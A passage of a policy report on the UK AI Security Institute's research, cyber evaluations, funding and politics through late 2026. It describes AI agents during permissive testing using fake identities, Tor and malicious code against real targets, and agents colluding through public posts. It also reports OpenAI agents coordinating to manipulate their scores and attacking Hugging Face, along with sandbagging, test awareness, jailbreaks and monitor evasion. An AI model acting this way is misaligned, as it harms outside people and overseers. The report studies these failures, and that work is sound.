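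The institute's researchers continued this work in 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues and were able to prepare. After two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

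Research on persuasion may have survived the renaming because it is easy to justify on security grounds. The 2025 team warned about people seeking to stir up unrest in rival countries. The 2026 team added that a misaligned AI system could win over its human auditors, which makes persuasion a loss-of-control problem as well.

### Voters, companionship and AI agents

Other societal research is harder to explain in that way. The AI Security Institute's first trends report, published in December 2025, devoted a chapter to societal impacts. The institute had surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 election. In randomised trials, people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet, and held no more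 false beliefs afterwards.

The institute also studied emotional reliance. In a survey of 2,028 people, chosen to match the census, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. In its summary, the institute rounded the 33% up to "over a third" of UK citizens, which is slightly too high but within the survey's margin of error. More importantly, the headline figure combines people who tried a chatbot once with people who depend on one, so the weekly and daily figures are a better guide to possible dependence.

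The researchers looked for signs of dependence by following a Reddit forum for users of the companion app CharacterAI. The forum normally had about 33 posts an hour. During one outage the rate rose more than thirtyfold, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. The people posting were probably the most attached users, so their posts show that some people suffer when the service fails but not how common this is.

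The chapter also covered AI agents in finance. The researchers classified more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services and found that new tools increasingly let the systems carry out transactions, such as transferring cryptocurrency, instead of only reading data.

UK AISI's work on human influence continued into 2026. Four of the five posts labelled "Human Influence" on its blog appeared after the renaming. The two most recent, from April and June 2026, concern models that flatter their users and whether AI systems say they are AI when asked.

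### What moved and what stopped

The institute kept its broad 2023 heading, "societal impacts", as a chapter title, but it now divides most of the work between human influence and societal resilience. The resilience team set out its approach in July 2025 in *Navigating the uncharted*, arguing that the greatest risks from new technologies usually come from how people deploy and adopt them. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a similar argument a year earlier when it criticised the government institute's focus on testing models.

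AISI also files some of its new crime research under resilience, including its July 2025 post on criminal misuse and *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). Mai and colleagues worked with police and policy experts to test whether chatbots can help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. They cite figures showing that romance fraud alone costs people in Britain £106 million a year. Chris Summerfield, who joined the institute in 2024 to lead its societal-impact work, is a co-author, so at least some of the same people were working on both societal impact and crime. An outsider cannot tell from the labels how much of the resilience work is now about crime.

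The institute gave up some of its original breadth. In 2023 the department wanted ways to measure AI's diffuse effects on society. In 2025 the AI Security Institute said it focused on impacts closely tied to what models can do, "as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects". It has not kept strictly to this focus, since in February 2026 it published a pilot study, run alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit, on how much AI raises workers' productivity.

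Bias is the only subject that clearly left the remit, and it is unclear how much research ended as a result. UK AISI's blog lists no posts about bias or discrimination from the year before the renaming or the 20 months after it. It also lists none of the tools for finding bias in training data that the founding paper had suggested. Some of the narrowing happened before Labour took office, since privacy and trust in institutions had already dropped out under Sunak.

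## How does the British institute divide its effort between measuring risks and reducing them?

Kyle's letter of February 2025 dealt with which risks the institute would study. That same year, the institute also began to put more work into mitigations, meaning technical ways of preventing the harm that its tests had shown to be possible. Until then it had mostly measured what models could do and passed the results to officials and developers.

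### Why testing was not enough

AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* argues that models were gaining dangerous abilities faster than researchers were finding ways to make them safe, and that evaluations can reveal this gap but not close it. After a year of building tests, the institute therefore planned to carry out and fund more research on mitigations. It started hiring for three teams and offered academics and non-profits grants of up to £200,000.

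One team would work on safeguards, the measures that stop people from misusing a model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor conversations, vet users and fix newly discovered weaknesses. The company also has to stop outsiders from hijacking a customer's AI system, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page the system will read. Open-weight models are the hardest to protect, because anyone who downloads one can train the refusals away, and the developer can no longer monitor or fix that copy.

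The other two teams would work on loss of control. Safeguards against misuse do little here because they are not designed to withstand a model that deliberately works around them. Control research is meant to limit the harm a misaligned system can do, but the institute expects control to become unreliable once systems are too capable for people to check. After that, safety would depend on alignment research producing systems that do not attempt harm.

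AISI did not measure the gap between progress in safety and progress in capability, which would be hard because the two have no common unit. Its own results supported the claim about misuse, since in May 2024 basic attacks had got past the safeguards of all four models it tried them on. The claim about loss of control was more of a forecast about systems that did not yet exist.

### The research agenda of May 2025

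The institute turned this argument into a plan in May 2025 with *Our Research Agenda*, which covers six areas of risk, two lines of research on measurement itself and three areas of solutions.

| Group | Area | Main question | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Cyber misuse | How much could AI help people attack computer systems? | Security |
| Risk | Dual-use science | Could models that are good at science help people misuse it? | Security |
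| Risk | Criminal misuse | How much does AI help criminals beyond what they can find online? | Security |
| Risk | Autonomous systems | Could models escape human control, and would they try? | Alignment |
| Risk | Societal resilience | What large-scale risks appear as AI spreads? | Societal impact |
| Risk | Human influence | How well can AI manipulate, persuade or deceive people? | Societal impact |
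| Measurement | Science of evaluations | Are test results accurate and useful for decisions? | Evaluations |
| Measurement | Capabilities post-training | What can a model do when experts get the most out of it? | Evaluations |
| Solution | Safeguard analysis | How well do defences against misuse work, and how can they improve? | Security |
| Solution | Control | How can people limit the harm from a misaligned system? | Alignment |
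| Solution | Alignment | How can developers prevent AI systems from attempting harm? | Alignment |

Four of the eleven rows cover security, more than any other area, but the count is weak evidence of how AISI divides its effort because AISI gave no budget or staff figures for any area. It also withheld details of its work on dual-use science.

Evaluations look small in the table only because most of the other areas use them too. The teams that study misuse usually work out how a harm could happen, build tests for the abilities needed to cause it, and then look for mitigations. For criminal misuse, the institute wrote both openly harmful and ambiguous requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, and reworded them many times. It gave them to several models, and another model graded each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The test was crude because it used single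 text requests and measured whether a model would comply, not whether its advice would work. The team tells developers about the gaps it finds in their models' refusal training.

The autonomous systems team borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to map how people might lose control of an AI system. One of these, fault tree analysis, starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The team then broke dangerous abilities into smaller skills and tested each separately. It built 50 tasks for self-replication. In one, a model had to smuggle out a copy of a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it.

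AISI says that when it chooses research areas, it favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced models make notably worse, and solutions that a government-backed organisation is best placed to deliver. The new criteria depend less on which experts are available than those of early 2024 did, and they address why a government should do the work.

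The criteria are still loose. AISI did not rank the areas or explain how each one qualified. Criminal misuse arguably fits the criteria worst, since fraudsters and people who make abuse images can often manage with older models. AISI may have included it simply because Kyle had asked for a team on it.

### How the alignment team chooses problems

Passing tests cannot establish that a very capable system is safe, so the alignment team begins by sketching a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Nobody can yet complete such an argument for a highly capable system, so the sketch has gaps. The team turns each gap into a research question that people can work on separately.

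Its first sketches concern honesty, because a deceptive system could hide the information people need to judge its safety. An honest system could also assist further alignment research with less risk of sabotage.

To show that an AI system answers honestly on questions too hard for its human supervisors to check, a developer must train it in a way that still rewards honesty. AISI's candidate method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, before he joined the institute. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that an honest debater can expose a lie by pointing to one false step that the judge can check.

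Debate has a known weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can hide a false step so well that an honest opponent cannot find it in any practical amount of time. The argument takes polynomial time to produce and exponential time to refute. For example, if an argument of *n* steps took *n*² operations to produce and 2ⁿ to refute, a 50-step argument would take 2,500 operations to produce and more than a quadrillion to refute. The team therefore asks under what conditions an honest debater can still win with a reasonable amount of computation.

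The developer must also show that the training worked. The team looks for "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a claim about a system holds once training has converged on a stable result. But training may not converge if the system never tries the behaviour that would have earned the highest reward. This raises the learning theory question of how to make a system explore enough.

Finally, the system has to stay honest when people use it and ask it new kinds of question. Developers can keep training a system during use, but this controls only its average behaviour. A single lie in a million answers could still do great damage if the system told it while checking the security of a power station.

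To deal with such rare failures, AISI defined a problem it calls eliciting bad contexts, which is to use a model's internal workings to find any inputs that would make it act maliciously. Because the problem is defined so narrowly, people who study the inside of neural networks can look for these inputs without having to explain the whole network, and people who work on debate can assume that someone else will solve this part and focus on the rest.

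Because the method relies on the sketch, researchers could answer every question on the team's list and still have an unsafe system if the team has overlooked a step. The proofs also rest on idealised assumptions, and AISI acknowledges that it needs experiments to find out whether debate improves results, whether training settles as the theory predicts and whether obfuscated arguments occur in practice. Honesty alone would not make an AI system a reliable alignment researcher, because it could be honest but wrong.

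### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute's publications suggest that testing remained a large part of its work. In December 2025 it compiled two years of test results from more than 30 models. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the government called the institute's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

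The testers usually ran each task ten times per model, averaged the results and tracked the best score so far. They did not name the models, so readers cannot tell which companies' models did well.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Length of hacking task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
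| Open-ended biology questions, relative to PhD-level experts | 40% below, 2022 | 60% above, 2025 |
| 11 simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The biology result sounds more like mastery than it is. The experts scored only 38%, so the best models were scoring about 61%.

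The institute also had some of the evidence on novices that it had lacked in 2024. It asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if one in five had succeeded with only the internet, just over half would have succeeded with a model.

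Carrying out instructions is harder than writing them, but the institute found in internal studies that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The institute gave no figures, however, and participants' determination may explain both their heavier use of the model and their success.

The safeguards result is the best evidence in the report that mitigations can work. The institute attributed the improvement to companies adding layers of defence, such as real-time monitoring. But the improvement was mostly in safeguards against biological misuse, and testers still found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests, for every system they tried. Differences in general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. More capable models are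 therefore not automatically safer, which supports the decision to work on mitigations separately.

The institute also looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests. It found no model that reasoned about sandbagging, although a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search relied on what the models wrote, so it could have missed sandbagging by a model that did not write down its reasoning.

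### The cyber tests of 2026

In the trends report, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and two new models then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

One of the two was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the institute tested in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first consists of hacking puzzles, as in 2024. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks; a year earlier, no model could complete any of them.

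The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack in many stages. Mythos Preview had ten attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) for each. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did three times, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial systems. A month later, a newer version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

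These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no human defenders or defensive software, and the tests did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say how well the model would do against a strong defence.

In July the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight and closed models. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs at The Last Ones, a cyber range. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on the range.

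The headline gap of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it came out. The institute treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also warned that the comparison does not predict how soon open-weight models will catch up with Mythos Preview. Barry's later estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a different index and a newer model, GLM-5.3.

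The comparison helps with planning mitigations because it suggests how long defenders have before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. Attackers would also pay less, since a full run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again. The work continued that month with a joint British and American assessment of another model, which NIST published as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

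The institute meanwhile built harder ranges with stronger defences. The hardest, Zero Energy, has no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary user could get them to do.

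Henry de Zoete wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Models passed it sooner, which is a problem for the institute's portfolio as well as for defenders. Once every run passes a test, the institute can no longer use it to tell which of the best models is more dangerous, so it has to keep building harder tests. That work takes up the time of engineers and security experts who could be working on mitigations.

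### The teams in late 2026

The AI Security Institute now describes its technical research as monitoring AI development, evaluating risks and advancing solutions. Its vacancy board, *Current openings at AI Security Institute*, is divided similarly. In October 2026 it listed a cyber and autonomous systems team and a chemistry and biology team under "Risks", an alignment team and a Red Team under "Solutions", and Human Influence under its own heading. The 2025 agenda had treated cyber misuse and autonomous systems as separate areas. The board did not list societal resilience, but it shows only teams with openings, so that team may still exist.

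The "Solutions" label overstates the institute's work on mitigations. AISI's *Expression of Interest* for the Red Team describes three sub-teams. One looks for misalignment in frontier models, another attacks safeguards against misuse, and the third stress-tests control measures. All three spend much of their time finding weaknesses, which is a form of measurement, although they also help companies fix them.

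| Team | Main work | Measuring or reducing risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber and autonomous systems | Tests of hacking and autonomy | Mostly measuring |
| Chemistry and biology | Tests of dangerous knowledge; safeguards | Both |
| Human Influence | Experiments on how AI sways people | Mostly measuring |
| Red Team | Attacks on safeguards and controls; search for misalignment | Mostly measuring |
| Model Transparency | Checks on whether tests and monitoring still work | Both |
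| Alignment | Methods for making systems honest | Mostly reducing |
| Agentic AI risk | How people could lose control of AI agents, and how to prevent it | Both |

The institute has a Model Transparency team because it can no longer assume that its own measurements are accurate. Models can recognise tests, and they may reason in ways that their written reasoning does not reveal. AISI's 2026 job notice, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, lists the team's work on detecting sandbagging and on open-weight models that game tests of their behaviour. The team also reviews companies' safety cases before the companies release a model.

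The agentic risk team was new in 2026. AISI explained that researchers understood much less about how people might lose control of AI agents than about cyber or biological risks, and that few practical mitigations existed. AISI's *Expression of Interest* for agentic controls and forensics also invites researchers to propose ideas outside the current agenda for understanding misbehaviour by systems more than a year away.

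### Should a government do alignment research?

The case for a government testing models is clearer than the case for it trying to align them. Companies train the models, so any method the institute invents would affect those models only if the companies adopted it. Companies can also try an idea on a frontier model during training, while the institute reportedly learns little about how they train their best models. A university could do much of the alignment team's mathematics equally well.

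It is also debatable whether the government should pay for this work, since a company that profits from a powerful system could reasonably pay to make it safe. And a theory that takes ten years to develop is a poor fit for a body whose remit can change when a new minister takes over.

Companies need models that behave well enough to sell now, so they have less reason to work on failures that might appear only in much more capable systems. Competition may also discourage them from sharing what they find. The institute offers its researchers freedom from "product pressure" and can publish methods for every developer to use. Universities have that freedom too, but they rarely have inside access to several competing companies. The institute's Model Transparency team has access to records of models' reasoning from more than one company, so it can compare how easy different models are to monitor.

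The best reason to do some of this work in government is that someone independent has to judge the companies' claims. If a developer presents a safety case for a very capable system, officials will need people who know where such arguments tend to fail, and trying to write one is a good way to learn that. This need justifies a small expert team more clearly than a large one. The institute can pay outsiders to do much of the remaining research, as it does through its Alignment Project grants.

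The institute would find it harder to stay independent if it helped design the methods it later judged. The Red Team's alignment sub-team already tests models before release and helps companies improve their alignment training. Doing both probably improves the advice, because the testers know where the models fail, but it also gives them a stake in finding that their advice worked.

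## What has the Burnham government asked of the British institute?

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer, a fellow Labour politician, as prime minister on 20 July 2026. His premiership can therefore show whether a new prime minister can change the institute's research without a change of party. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote that week, in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, that Britain's success with AI would depend largely on his government's choices in its first few months.

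Burnham began by moving the institute to the Cabinet Office and promoting Kanishka Narayan to attend Cabinet as AI minister, with a second post in the enlarged business department. Neither change gave the institute a new subject to study, but its work did change that summer because a test went wrong.

### The testing incident of July 2026

AI agents that the institute was testing on two hacking challenges acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, according to the institute's technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). The institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

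In the most elaborate case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to approve the code, and used the anonymity network Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Another agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge. Other agents found the messages and used the accounts and files it had left for them. The attacks failed, and the institute knows of no harm to anyone.

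The institute's own choices had made this possible. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models "under deliberately permissive conditions" to learn what an attacker could get out of them. It had therefore given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block malicious activity. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it had no monitoring that could detect deception as it happened. The challenges were also close to impossible, which may have led the agents to try more inventive methods.

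These conditions explain how the agents could attack strangers, but only partly why they did. Most people would expect a human tester not to con a stranger, even if nobody had forbidden it. At first the institute could not tell whether the agents knew that their targets were real. It later replayed the scenario and reported, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. That makes a misunderstanding less likely, though the model may not have believed the testers.

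The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, set up real-time monitoring and reassessed its test designs, and could resume most of the work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several of its teams worked on these changes with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The incident therefore took staff away from other research and delayed the riskiest tests by about two months.

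The institute kept some permissive testing. It still disabled the companies' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, which *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes. Agents need the open internet less often, and the institute now has to justify giving them access.

The accident also led the Red Team to check, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whether the model would launch similar attacks during a hacking test. This time another AI model simulated the whole environment, so nothing the agent did could reach a real person. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. The models' behaviour, rather than the new prime minister, had turned a test of hacking skill into a line of alignment research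 within two months.

### The October package

Burnham's government made its largest decision about the institute in the Budget of 28 October. The chancellor, John Healey, had announced an additional £120 million for it four days earlier in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This is nearly twice the institute's current annual budget of £66 million. The Treasury gave the figure as a single sum, so the annual increase depends on how many years it covers. Over three years, it would add £40 million a year, an increase of about 60%.

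The Treasury said the money was for testing new systems, researching capabilities and risks, and developing technical standards to reduce those risks. It did not reserve a share for any of them, so the institute's managers could spend most of the money on alignment or most of it on hacking tests and still meet that description. Only the standards item calls for a particular kind of work, because writing rules for others to follow is different from finding out what a model can do.

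The wider package came to about £600 million, according to Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), so the institute received roughly a fifth of it. Two cyber defence projects together received more than the institute. A National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend British networks, received £60 million, and a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure received £70 million. The Treasury also promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. It listed this separately from the institute's money, although the institute had published a pilot study on productivity in February.

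The Treasury gave an economic reason for the package, arguing that Britain would gain from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand AI-enabled threats. Peter Kyle had made a similar argument in 2025, as had Michelle Donelan in 2023. The timing suggests that the summer's events also influenced the decision. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which had increased the pressure on governments to act.

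### A separate laboratory for biology

The package also included £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, with £65 million for monitoring diseases and developing medical countermeasures against priority pathogens, and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will start by working to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

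The institute's chemistry and biology team measures whether models can help people make dangerous agents, and how well the companies' safeguards prevent this. The lab, by contrast, will use AI against outbreaks, whether or not AI helped cause them. The government has not said that the lab will take over any of the institute's tests, and in October the institute was still recruiting for its own team.

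The lab's work could still come to overlap with the institute's. The lab's mission includes understanding and preventing biological threats, including those "enabled by advances in AI", and a minister looking for savings might one day ask why Britain needs two groups of experts on AI and biology. In the meantime, the lab will probably compete with the institute for staff, since few people know both fields well.

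The lab's funding and independence are good reasons to keep the testing where it is. OpenAI has promised the lab £100 million in computing power and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Together, these contributions are worth up to twice the government's. A lab that relies on the companies' credits would be badly placed to report that their models help people make weapons. The lab will also be an independent non-profit, so the government would find it harder to give it the secret information that some of these tests require, though the lab is to work closely with government agencies.

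### The directors' letter

In a four-page letter dated 29 November, the institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, gave Burnham a much more alarming account of AI than anything in the Treasury's announcement. Burnham had the letter published the next day. It said that the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

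The directors drew partly on company figures, which ai-monitor, a critical German blog, summarised in *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). For each day of their own work, OpenAI researchers now direct almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year. Without human help, the agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that take several hours. At Anthropic, AI models lead 26% of research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR, the non-profit evaluator, estimates that, as a result, models are now improving about twice as fast as before. This estimate is probably the most useful of these figures, because the others measure how much work the companies hand to agents, not how much faster the research goes.

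The rest of the letter concerned people's ability to keep up with AI agents. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged some 100,000 transcripts there, and people read about 50 of them. The directors also described a July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another spent five days coordinating to manipulate their own scores, and about 700 of them then attacked the site. OpenAI found out when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

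The institute found that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests. This makes tests of how a model behaves less reliable, but it hardly affects the hacking results, because a model that breaks into a network is able to do so whether or not it recognises the test.

The other result concerns using one AI system to supervise another. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations when it monitored another model, and 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. The increase is unexpected, since the monitor had more information. Perhaps the reasoning contained justifications that the monitor accepted. If so, developers will have to be careful about what they show to an AI supervisor.

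The directors concluded that existing safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. They thought capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but called themselves "highly uncertain" about this. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, added that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

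### What Burnham did with the letter

Burnham quoted the directors' conclusion, including their uncertainty, to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. His office was less cautious in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), where he described the world as "approaching a dangerous tipping point". He called for an international agreement on four principles:

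- People can control AI systems, notice when something is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The institute already worked on control, independent testing and misuse, so these principles required little new research. Burnham also asked it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered its evaluations to AI companies and its expertise to other countries.

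The work on standards had already started when Burnham took office. The institute belongs to a network of ten members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union, which completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice that week, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But a request from the prime minister with a deadline will probably make that work a higher priority. The institute has little more than 100 technical staff, so it will have to take some people off research to write standards and advise foreign governments, at least until it has spent the new money on recruitment.

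By early December the government had taken some of these decisions and only announced its intentions on others.

| Measure | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to the Cabinet Office | July | Decided; the institute's website still named its old department |
| £120 million for the institute | October | Included in the Budget |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | October | Funded; government setting it up |
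| Powers to inspect AI companies | October | Proposed; needs Parliament's approval |
| AI Cabinet Committee, with Burnham in the chair | 30 November | Creation announced |
| International standards | 30 November | Due before the Miami meeting |
| Evaluations for companies, help for other countries | 30 November | An offer that nobody has to accept |
| "Manchester Compact" on the four principles | 30 November | An aim for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |

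The Prime Minister's Office also said that the Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. That sum covers far more than the institute, and adding it to the October figures would risk counting the same money twice, because both come from the same Budget.

Burnham has therefore changed the institute's resources and standing more than its subjects. None of these announcements removed a subject, whereas Kyle's letter had removed bias. On self-improvement, the institute influenced Burnham more than he influenced it. It was already studying whether AI systems could conduct their own research when he took office, and its directors persuaded him to treat the matter as urgent. The Treasury had promised the money a month before the directors wrote, so they had less reason to exaggerate a danger that their institute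 exists to study.

### Complaints from Parliament

In July the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), says in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute did not confirm the request until September, and then proposed a date when Parliament would be in recess. Byrne told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

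The institute was dealing with its testing incident and a change of department for much of that time, which may explain the delay. But its duties come from ministers rather than an act of Parliament, so committee questions are one of the few ways MPs can find out what it does.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, raised the Hugging Face attack with Narayan on 4 September. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what companies had to report after such an incident, how sure the government was that companies tested their models properly, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also objected that Matt Clifford, whose 2025 plan had recommended expanding the institute, was taking a lobbying job with Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funder.

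### Should the institute get legal powers?

Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that by October the institute was treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. People who want to strengthen it have proposed setting out its duties in statute and giving it powers to demand access to models and records and to stop releases. Some of these proposals have better arguments behind them than others.

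A statute, which Labour had promised in opposition, would be the smallest change. It could stop the next minister from changing the institute's main duties and require the institute to report to MPs. But Parliament might define those duties too narrowly. A list written in 2023 might well have left out the study of AI agents that recruit one another on GitHub. Parliament could avoid this by giving the institute a broad duty to study serious risks from AI and letting its managers choose the research.

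The case for compulsory access became stronger in 2026. According to ai-monitor, the directors' letter shows that companies use their most capable models internally for months before an outside tester sees them, and never release some of them. Testing before release comes too late to catch what those models do inside the company. OpenAI also did not discover the Hugging Face attack itself, so a duty to report known incidents would not have been enough. An outsider would have needed to examine the company's monitoring.

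The main argument against compulsion is that cooperation has worked. Cavanaugh and Singer treat the institute's early access to Anthropic's Mythos models as a sign of trust, and argue that it helps national security and growth. They do not conclude that access should stay voluntary, but a company that shares its models freely with researchers might well share less with inspectors who could compel it. Most of the companies are also American, and Britain would struggle to enforce an order against a firm that preferred to keep its models out of the country.

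This is a serious practical objection, but Anthropic's cooperation is weak evidence about what a company with something to hide would do. The government could back a voluntary arrangement with powers it rarely used, as happens in many inspected industries. The institute would also need to show that it can protect what it receives. Companies could fairly cite July, when the institute's own agents got out of control and it took up to three days to notice.

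A power to block releases is the hardest to justify at present, because a regulator that bans a product needs a test it can defend in court, and the institute does not have one. The institute would also sometimes have to rule on its own advice to companies. A separate regulator could make the decision and use the institute's findings as evidence, but companies might then become as guarded with the institute as with the regulator.

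Burnham indicated that international agreement on common principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The inspection clause proposed for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could apply to companies sooner, because that bill is already under way. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office promised to pass the bill and listed its rules for essential services, data centres and reporting attacks, but did not mention inspections of AI companies.

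## How did the American institute choose its work under Biden?

Like the British institute, the American one started without a statute, but it had less freedom to choose its first projects. DSIT named four subjects and let the British institute's managers decide what to do about them, whereas President Biden gave NIST a list of things to produce, most with due dates, before the American institute existed.

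### The tasks in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. He listed harms including fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security, and divided the work among many departments. Several of NIST's tasks concerned "dual-use foundation models", which he defined as large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. His examples were models that help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

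The main tasks for the Commerce Department and NIST, from the text of *Executive Order 14110* in the Federal Register (2023), were these:

| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
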